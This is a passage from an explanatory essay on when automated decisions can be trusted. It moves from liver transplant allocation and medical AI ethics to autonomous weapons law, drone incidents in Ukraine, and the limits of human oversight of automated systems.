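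Later figures are less impressive but still favourable. When the yearly counts that NHS Blood and Transplant published in October 2025 are pooled, 10.9% of adults who joined the non-emergency list in the three years to March 2017 had, within a year, died or become too ill to stay on it. Among those who joined between March 2018 and September 2024, the figure was 8.6%, or roughly 23 fewer per 1,000 people listed, despite the pandemic.

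It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the score, because the move to a national list happened at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list helped by getting livers to regions with many very ill patients. The death rate also doesn't show how survivors fare during the wait. Of the adults who joined the list in the year to March 2017, 14% were still on it a year later, compared with 26% of those who joined in the year to March 2024. BBC News found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. One younger patient told the patient organisations about secretly planning suicide after two years on the list, and received a transplant at 27.

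So defenders and critics can both be right about the facts. The scheme has probably done some good if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, but the same results look much worse if the aim includes survival beyond five years or a bearable life while waiting.

The official review has largely agreed with the critics, judging by PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 response to a draft. The draft recommended a need-based score that could include quality of life but would not use age as an "unadjusted" variable. It also recommended an appeals process and a calculator for patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that statisticians were still working out the effects of the recommendations in November. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe,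 who had co-written a 2023 critique of the score, would help lead the implementation of its recommendations. PSC Support complains that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

Including quality of life will require further value choices. Someone's misery on the waiting list is a reason to give them a liver sooner. But some health systems weight the years *after* treatment by quality, which can give disabled people lower priority because their remaining years count for less. A new score could easily do both, and patients would need to know how it uses quality of life.

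### Whose values rank the treatments?

A patient who needs a liver cannot choose the weights in the score, because other patients need the same liver. That reason mostly does not apply when a patient is choosing among treatments for herself.

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that ranking treatments by how long patients live assumes that living longer is what the patient wants most. Doctors used to make that assumption themselves, and they spent decades learning to ask patients instead. Building it into software brings back the old paternalism in a form that is harder to notice. McDougall wants "value-flexible" software, which would take the patient's priorities into account when it ranks the options.

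Suppose one drug gives a patient 26 months of life, ten of them with painful nerve damage, and another gives 22 months, two of them with nerve damage. A program that ranks by survival puts the first drug higher. With a value-flexible program, the patient would say how much a month with nerve damage is worth to her compared with a good month. If it is worth *w*, the first drug gives her the equivalent of 16 + 10*w* good months and the second 20 + 2*w*. They tie when *w* is one half. A pianist might well set *w* lower and choose the second drug, while someone hoping to see a grandchild born in two years might choose the first whatever *w* is, to live that long.

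That last patient is a problem for value-flexible software, since no trade-off between good and bad months captures what she wants. The designers would have chosen which values she could express, and a menu of sliders could make her think that nothing else was relevant.

Another philosopher, Ezio Di Nucci, replied that McDougall confuses advice with decisions. A program can report which drug extends life most, and the doctor and patient can then decide whether longer life is what matters. Di Nucci also thinks machine learning could make medicine more personal. His distinction between advice and decisions is fair if the screen shows "ranked by expected survival" and lists the alternatives with their side effects, but it is much weaker if the screen shows "recommended", because the patient may never learn of a second drug worth discussing. Honest labelling could therefore address much of McDougall's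 worry without any sliders.

### Patients who cannot say what they want

When patients are unconscious or too confused to state any priorities, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more personal version that would use a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails, social media posts and past medical choices.

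The main objection to the first kind is that it treats the patient as a member of a group. If 80% of people like her would refuse a ventilator, that seems a poor reason to say *she* refused. The personal version partly avoids this problem because it draws on what she wrote and did. But few people discuss ventilators in their emails, so the model would have to infer a decision about dying from remarks on other subjects. It would also need access to private messages that she may never have wanted her family or doctors to use.

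Accuracy is a misleading test for either kind. In the ventilator example, a program that answers "refuse" for everybody is right 80% of the time, which is better than the relatives, even though it uses no information about the individual patient. Its errors all affect people who wanted treatment and would die without it. If wrongly letting someone die is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping them alive, then by the same reasoning as for the treatment threshold, withholding the ventilator requires 90% confidence that the patient would refuse it, so 80% isn't enough. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad would need only 50%.

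Even good tests usually compare the program's answers with what healthy people say about an imagined illness. People often change their minds once they are ill, and many adapt to disabilities they had expected to find unbearable. A program could therefore predict a patient's past opinions very well and still be wrong about what she would want now.

Relatives might still find a prediction useful, especially if they have no idea what the patient wanted and dread guessing. It would be sensible to show them the prediction as evidence, with the reasons for it, and leave them free to disagree. This would not satisfy everyone, since people in the life-support experiments approved less of the decision even when an AI had only made the recommendation.

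### Does the doctor need an explanation?

Suppose that a program predicts very accurately but nobody can say how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor may trust it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories have often led medicine to harmful treatments. In his view, a treatment is justified by good evidence that it works in the patients who will receive it, and he would hold software to the same standard.

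Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They think a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque program's results if the process behind them is reliable. Evidence of reliability would include formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes upset its results, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a doctor who is justified in believing a result may still not be justified in acting on it, because that also depends on what the patient values.

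Neither argument resolves Joshua Hatherley's worry, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, that a patient cannot trust a program even if it is reliable. London could accept this and reply that the patient would rather survive than have a richer kind of trust. That may be true for a brain scan, but it is less convincing for a decision about a ventilator, where the patient also needs someone who can answer for the choice.

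A pneumonia model from a few decades ago helps show what explanations can do. It predicted a lower risk of complications for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they did better. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it might have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that kept them safe. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model, and the case became a standard argument for models that people can read.

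The other failure concerns the liver score, which predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Cancer patients rarely got livers through the score for most of the scheme's first three years, which led to a revision in 2022. The score uses ordinary regression models whose coefficients anyone can inspect, so it is not technically a black box. But it used separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data, and the flaw appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through both. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the case to argue for transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

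Some defenders of the score replied that cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should increase her predicted survival time.

London is right that a readable model isn't necessarily a sensible one. Testing the liver score on invented patients revealed more than reading its coefficients did, and the same method works on a program nobody can read. But predicting old records accurately isn't enough either, because the asthma model would have passed that test. A hospital has to find out what happens to patients when doctors act on the predictions.

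Some explanations don't depend on how the model works. Meredith needed someone to tell her that the score stopped counting at five years and why. She didn't need to understand the regression, and the health service could have explained the five-year limit and the reason for it even if the rest of the program had been completely opaque.

### Asking a language model

Critics of the liver score could at least identify its five-year limit and campaign against it. Clinicians and patients can now ask the same kinds of question of general-purpose language models, which have no published threshold or target to inspect. The practical way to learn which factors affect such a model's answers is to vary a case and see whether the answer changes.

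In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in many versions that differed only in the patient's described background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors judged appropriate. A patient's background is sometimes medically relevant, but it is hard to think of a medical reason why a rich patient with the same symptoms should need more scans.

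For another test, reported in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered well-known ethical puzzles in ways that *should* change the answer. In one puzzle, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but some models still discussed overriding their refusal, apparently because they recognised the original case and answered that instead.

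Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may well do better. The tests remain useful because a hospital can repeat them whenever its supplier changes the model. A model that passes them responds to the right details but may still give some of them the wrong weight.

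## What would justify trust in a weapon that selects its own targets?

Doctors can reject a program's advice, but nobody approves an autonomous weapon's specific target after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will hit. So users have to decide whether to trust the weapon before they launch it, and the law sets the minimum they should expect of it.

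### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, the rules on how wars are fought, gives anyone who plans or carries out an attack three main duties. *Distinction* means aiming only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precautions* means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing methods and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm turns out to be excessive.

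All three appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding custom. The duties apply to people, so a commander who launches a drone must be satisfied that the attack will be lawful, however the drone makes its choices.

Under the treaty, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but no article defines how much doubt is enough. Software usually needs a number, such as 95% confidence, so somebody has to choose one.

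### One attack from start to finish

An army might send out a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. The drone is programmed to destroy mobile rocket launchers inside a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. It detects a truck beside a farmhouse.

| Step | What a test can measure | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a vehicle | How many vehicles the drone misses | Where to search, and for how long |
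| Identify it as a launcher | How often the drone confuses launchers with civilian trucks | How sure is sure enough |
| Check the people nearby | How often it recognises a white flag or a wounded soldier | What to make of ambiguous behaviour |
| Estimate the harm | How close its estimates come to the real number of people hurt | What to assume about a house it can't see into |
| Weigh harm against advantage | Whether it obeys a limit that someone has set | What the limit should be |
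| Choose the moment and angle | How far from the target it lands | How much risk to accept by waiting |
| Strike or abort | How often it turns away in time | Which changes should stop an attack |

A weapon's error rates aren't enough to judge the risk to civilians without knowing how many military and civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose the drone recognises 95% of launchers, mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers and examines every vehicle once. In a stretch of desert with 20 launchers and 40 civilian trucks, it will pick out about 19 launchers and probably no trucks. In a farming district with 20 launchers and 2,000 civilian trucks, it will pick out about 19 launchers and 20 trucks, so more than half of its targets will be civilian.

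The designers could make the drone more cautious. If it mistook only 0.1% of trucks for launchers but recognised only 60% of launchers, it would pick out 12 launchers and two trucks in the same district. That would spare 18 trucks but leave seven more launchers free to fire. Tests can supply all these numbers, but someone still has to decide whether two trucks are too many.

Weighing harm against advantage is harder to test, because no record contains the right answers. A launcher may be about to fire on a town, or it may have broken down. Its military value also depends on the commander's plan and on events elsewhere, which the drone can't see. The commander could do the weighing in advance by forbidding any attack with a civilian within 100 metres. The drone would then only have to detect people, which its makers could test. But a limit set before launch stays the same for the whole hour.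 If it allows for two civilian deaths, the drone will attack a launcher that no longer works even when the strike is expected to kill two civilians.

A drone may also be physically unable to abort late in its dive. If it can't turn away in the last three seconds, it will hit whatever has arrived by then, and a car at 30 mph covers about 40 metres in that time. A radio link would let a person stop the attack earlier, but Danks told Increment that an enemy would try very hard to press any off button. He wants a person to decide before the mission begins whether to send the weapon at all. A drone that aborts on its own needs no radio link, but an enemy who knew its rule could prevent attacks by parking a bus next to every launcher.

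### Why soldiers may have no route to trust

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop trust in an autonomous weapon. Heather Roff works on the ethics of military technology, and their argument builds on Danks's distinction between knowing what an agent will do and knowing why. It has five steps:

1. One kind of trust depends only on predictability and reliability, and it suits any artefact.
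2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous won't be predictable enough for this kind of trust in the complex, changing conditions of war.
3. Soldiers therefore need a deeper, interpersonal trust, which comes from understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. Armies currently buy weapons, train soldiers and deploy both in ways that prevent such trust from developing.
5. So soldiers have no route to trusting an autonomous weapon.

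In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust. Thin trust is enough for a rifle. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training can't cover every situation. An autonomous weapon fits neither case because it adapts to new situations as a soldier does but has no human beliefs or desires for soldiers to understand. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, soldiers can trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is, at least for the near future.

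Roff and Danks's argument is about machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal, which they thought would probably arrive in the near future. A drone that only recognises a shape and steers into it is much simpler, so their second step may not apply to it. But it can still kill people its users didn't expect it to, because they don't know who will be standing next to the target.

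### How predictable does a weapon have to be?

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* answers the second step by arguing that unpredictability affects how, when and where an army may use an autonomous weapon, but doesn't support a conclusion about all such weapons. The imaginary drone is a good example, because the same error rates are tolerable in the desert and terrible in the farming district.

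A weapon can also be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. We can't predict a strong chess program's next move, but we know it will be legal. Similarly, soldiers might not know which route a drone will take but still know that it will never attack outside its assigned area or after its time limit. To obey these limits, the drone needs only a clock and a reliable position reading, though jamming can disrupt the reading. A guarantee that the drone will never attack a civilian is much weaker, because it depends on the drone's ability to recognise one.

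Confining a weapon to suitable places also works only as long as those places stay suitable. Danks told Increment that engineers are good at building systems that work well in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at recognizing which context they are in or noticing when it changes. A weapon might be safe to use against warships in an otherwise empty sea until a boat full of refugees arrives. So the second step is too strong as a claim about every autonomous weapon, but it is close to right about weapons used in towns.

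### Do soldiers need to know its values?

The third step is open to a different challenge. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, from a British defence think tank, describes trust in AI as expectations about how it will behave, without reference to any intentions or morality. It adds that better performance won't create this trust without changes in command, culture and training. If that is right, soldiers can do without thick trust in the weapon, but good test results alone won't be enough.

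A mistaken shooting shows how little thick trust can guarantee. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Modern War Institute at West Point), Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted them and authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

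Nothing in this account suggests that Ramos misjudged the men's values, but the platoon had the wrong target. Agreement between the sources may also have been less reassuring than it seemed. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But if they share a mistaken belief about where their own side is, they are hardly better than one source. Software that combines several sensors has the same weakness when one faulty map affects them all.

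Values still matter when the facts are unclear. If two drones with identical error rates can't tell whether a truck is a launcher, one may attack while the other circles and then flies home. A soldier or a farmer nearby would care a great deal about the difference, so Roff and Danks are right that a reliability score leaves out something important. But soldiers can learn a weapon's priorities from its designers and testers, without forming any bond with the machine.

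### Three remedies

Roff and Danks suggest three changes, and their slides raise the possibility that armies may need all of them.

The first is a specialist handler, an idea that Wood later developed. This makes sense for an expensive machine that stays with one unit, but less so for cheap drones that fly once and explode. A handler could never get to know an individual drone, only its software, which may change every few weeks.

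The second is for the whole unit to train with the weapon, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Soldiers would learn some of its behavior, such as how long it pauses before a doorway. The training could also give them the false confidence that Danks's passengers had in their car, unless the exercises included people acting as frightened civilians and as opponents trying to trick the weapon.

The third is a new process for developing and buying weapons, so that everyone involved understands what they are for and how they work. This is probably the most important change, because a handler can't explain priorities that the manufacturer never disclosed. British policy already partly does this. *Principles into Practice* describes a defence rule, JSP 936, that requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their working lives. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*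 (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot raises the related idea of "meaningful human certification". Either approach would depend on realistic tests, because passing a test in the desert doesn't show how a weapon will perform in a town.

None of this works if the army isn't interested. Roff told the Carnegie Council that even the best machine won't be used as its designers intended unless the organisation's culture is ready for it and its operators are well trained.

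Soldiers seem to want some of the same things. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that US service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a strong opponent. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which covers the same research, reports that they trusted machines more if the machines were non-lethal, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. The research measures what would make soldiers trust a weapon, not whether that trust would be justified, but human supervision and a low rate of misidentification are sensible conditions.

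A commander who knew a drone's error rates in similar places, its priorities under uncertainty and its record of aborting in time would have good reason to trust it to attack launchers in an empty desert. The same evidence would give the commander reason not to send it to the farming district.

### Would machines break fewer rules?

Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion, hatred or grief for dead friends. A machine has none of these feelings. It also has no life to protect, so an army can send it close to a doubtful target and have it hold fire until someone shoots. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, a well-known defender of this view, has proposed an "ethical governor" to block unlawful attacks. An article from NDU Press (2020), the US National Defense University's publisher, accepts that autonomous weapons are also typically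 more precise.

The strongest part of this case is that a machine can wait. The law requires only feasible precautions, and watching for another minute is more feasible when no soldier's life depends on acting now. But this helps only if the army wants a machine that waits. A cheap drone has a small battery, and an army that buys thousands of them may prefer that each one hit something before its battery runs out.

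A machine without fear or hatred also has no reluctance to kill. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a commander who plans a massacre needs many people to go along with it. With enough drones, the commander would need far fewer. Autonomous weapons might therefore reduce crimes in an army that tries to obey the law, but make them easier to commit in one that doesn't.

Ramos disagrees, despite having made a terrible mistake as a human decision-maker. Ramos writes that software combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but that it should inform the decision and not make it. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But in a street, a crouching child may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks a machine matching patterns of pixels can't judge which.

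Humans get this wrong too, as they did in the 2009 shooting. That shooting is evidence for giving people better information, but it doesn't show that a person would do better than a machine. To test that, researchers would have to give the same staged scenes to soldiers alone, soldiers with software, and software alone, and count how often each shot the wrong person. One incident isn't enough to support Ramos's claim that AI *structurally* can't replace human judgement. Still, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to deploy the machine, because the people living where it is used will suffer if the claim for it is wrong.

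### Mercy

Other opponents would object even to a machine that never broke a rule. An ICRC expert complained that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). On this view, a machine can't decide to spare someone because it can't understand what killing them would take away.

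George Orwell wrote that while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, partly because that detail made the man seem too much like himself. A drone that followed the law perfectly would have killed the man. Designers could add a rule to spare people who are half-dressed, but it wouldn't cover a man washing his face or reading a letter.

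A supporter can answer that mercy is unreliable and that another soldier in Orwell's place might have fired, whereas a weapon built to attack only vehicles would spare every man in the trench. That is a very good answer for the men in the trench, but it doesn't satisfy those who believe that nobody should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them. They would object even if a machine killed fewer people, so better test results can't settle this part of the dispute.

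The NDU Press article also warns that governments may go to war more readily. If a weapon halved civilian deaths in each war but made wars more than twice as common, more civilians would die in total, even though the weapon's record in individual attacks would look excellent.

### What has happened in Ukraine

Two incidents in Ukraine are the best-documented cases in which weapons that picked their own targets may have killed people, but the evidence is better for one than for the other.

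In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who runs a drone company, described a test from two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Human-piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

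This account comes from a manufacturer who thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack. The cause of death was also inferred from bodies the pilots found afterwards, although soldiers at that front die in many ways. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. The test probably took place, but nobody has published figures on what the drones hit or missed.

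The second incident is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The main account is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in the New York Times. According to The Insider, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had chosen the gas station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the target during the final approach. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

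Nobody seriously disputes the deaths or the computer in the wreckage, which Nvidia recognised from photographs as its own product. The finding that software chose the target comes from Ukrainian investigators. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that they recovered unencrypted images and code from drones that had come down without exploding, and worked out from the code which objects the software looked for. A researcher in Washington called the Nvidia chip the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. The code seems to be stronger evidence, since Nvidia points out that its chip has many uses, but the public knows about the code through Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Experts believe that these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills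 three Ukrainians* (2026). Russia and Ukraine had both previously used AI in drones to hit targets that an operator had picked.

If the investigators are right, the drone failed at navigation rather than at choosing its target. It was heading for propane tanks, as its makers intended, but flew into a wall. Better navigation would have taken it to full tanks at a filling station where people buy fuel. The people who sent it had already made the worst decision, and software that recognises propane tanks can't determine whether anyone is standing beside them or whether the station has any military use.

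Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law can't cope with such attacks, because the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that the law requires an attacker to predict and explain a weapon's choices fully in advance. That overstates the duty of precaution, which requires only what is feasible. But the article is right about verification, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't check what it has found. Any check has to come from the drone itself or from a very careful choice of where to send it.

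### AI-supported targeting in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, raises a separate question about software that helps people choose targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

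Critics have connected this concern with a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The campaign, the strike and the warnings are documented, but the claim that AI helped select the school is an allegation, and general testimony about the speed of AI targeting isn't evidence for it. People have bombed schools by mistake without software, for example because they used old maps. To establish AI's role, investigators would need to know which system, if any, proposed the target, what data it used and what the person who approved the strike saw.

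### American policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2023 version of the directive also requires a review of autonomous weapons. The term "autonomous weapons" is itself disputed, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

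In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would turn the review process into law and explain what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Testers would check it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

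These provisions would supply much of the evidence that a commander needs. Records of the weapon's logic would help to explain why it held its fire, and near misses would reveal problems that a count of civilian deaths would miss, much as the school-bus violations did for Waymo. But manual control is of little use once an enemy has jammed the radio, and the draft doesn't settle how much civilian harm is excessive. The Pentagon's own budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would run the tests, while the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft was a committee's proposal, which Congress could still change or drop.

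### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they agreed that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument on them during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

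Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, and Britain didn't join 50 states in a statement calling for negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

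Decisions need consensus, so one state can block them. Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes the last night of bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about 2 a.m., the text called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone from the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement".

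Russia is right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, and the gas station would have been an unlawful target with or without a new treaty. But the existing duties don't specify what a weapon must be able to recognise, or where an army may send one that can't recognise it, and more detailed rules could. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, observes that regulators talk about human control but rarely about trusting the system to behave as intended. This is understandable, since a government can inspect an enemy's written rules more easily than the priorities in the enemy's software.

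The UN and the ICRC want to ban any weapon whose operator can't predict the outcome of using force, and any autonomous weapon that deliberately targets people. The first ban would turn Roff and Danks's worry about predictability into a legal limit, so its effect would depend largely on how predictable a weapon had to be. The second rests mainly on the moral objection to machines killing people, and would apply however accurate the weapon was.

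The Bakhmut test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, would probably break both bans, because the drones attacked anything in the area, including people. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case. It killed three people, but it was searching for propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people might not cover it.

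## Does human oversight make these decisions safe to delegate?

Human oversight helps only if the person in charge can tell when the machine is wrong and still has time to act. Oversight is the usual response to doubts about a machine. A hospital can give its doctors the final say, a company can put a safety driver in a test car, and the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But in experiments people often fail to notice the machine's errors, and they seem to do worst when they have nothing to check it against.

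### Deciding, approving and intervening

A person can use a machine's advice to make a decision, approve each of the machine's actions beforehand, or watch it act and step in if something goes wrong.

| | Machine advises, person decides | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine acts, person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | A remote assistant picks a way round a closed road | A driver confirms a lane change | A safety driver watches and brakes if necessary |
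| Ward | A doctor reads a sepsis score and examines the patient | A doctor signs an antibiotic order drafted by software | A nurse stops a pump that adjusts its own dose |
| Strike | An analyst studies a list of possible targets | A commander confirms one target | An operator calls off a drone in flight |

A doctor who reads a sepsis score usually has at least a few minutes to check it, and can get information the program didn't have by talking to the patient. An analyst with a machine-generated list of targets may have hours, but can't check the list without other evidence about who is in each building.

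Approving each act takes time. An officer who has to approve 100 targets in an eight-hour shift can spend almost five minutes on each. If software proposes 1,000, that falls to 29 seconds, which is enough to check that the picture shows a house but not to find out who lives there. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that with the targeting software Maven, 20 people in a US Army corps matched a unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Much of the work saved was presumably clerical, but some of those staff may also have been able to notice mistakes.

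Nobody could approve everything a car does. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to see a child and respond, a car going 17 mph, like the one in Santa Monica, travels 37 feet in that time.

Intervening is hard because the supervisor has to predict what the machine will do as well as what will happen on the road. When a ball rolls into the street, a safety driver may expect the car to slow down, but at 30 mph, waiting one second to check brings the car 44 feet closer. A driver who always brakes without waiting gains little from delegating the decision. To intervene in time, a nurse overseeing automated dosing needs an alarm that sounds before the dose does harm, and a drone operator needs a working radio link and a drone that can still turn away.

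### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

Researchers can measure *over-reliance* as the share of wrong advice that someone follows, and *under-reliance* as the share of right advice that someone rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), drawing on earlier research, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell a system's right advice from its wrong advice and acting on the difference. Someone who always agrees with a very accurate system will get good results without having this ability.

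Both failures can be fatal. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 95 right. A reviewer follows 90% of its wrong advice and rejects 5% of its right advice.

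| | Right advice (95 cases) | Wrong advice (5 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows it | 90.25 right decisions | 4.5 errors |
| Reviewer rejects it | 4.75 new errors | 0.5 errors corrected |

The reviewer corrects half an error on average and adds 4.75, so the total rises from 5 to 9.25. In general, let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *o* the reviewer's over-reliance and *u* the reviewer's under-reliance. Review reduces the number of errors only if

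(1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*) > *a* × *u*

This reviewer would help only if they rejected fewer than one in 190 of the system's correct recommendations. Even a reviewer who caught every error would make things worse if they rejected more than one in 19 correct recommendations.

Improving the system makes the reviewer's job harder. If the system were right in 99 of 100 cases and the reviewer behaved as before, review would correct 0.1 errors and add 4.95. The reviewer might also get worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

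The formula counts all errors as equally bad, which is a value choice. Suppose the system proposes 100 attacks, 95 on rocket launchers and five mistakenly on civilian trucks. On average, the reviewer then saves half a truck and lets 4.75 launchers go. Judged only by the number of errors, the reviewer should be removed. But someone who thinks hitting a civilian truck is more than 9.5 times as bad as missing a launcher would keep the reviewer, unless a stricter threshold in the software could save as many trucks while letting fewer launchers go.

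A reviewer who sees only the system's alerts also cannot catch the patients it misses, such as the 25 missed at the higher alert threshold on the invented sepsis ward. Nurses who had come to depend on the alerts might stop looking for these patients. When people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, researchers call it an error of *omission*, as opposed to an error of *commission*, in which someone acts on wrong advice.

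### Identifying planes and choosing targets

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

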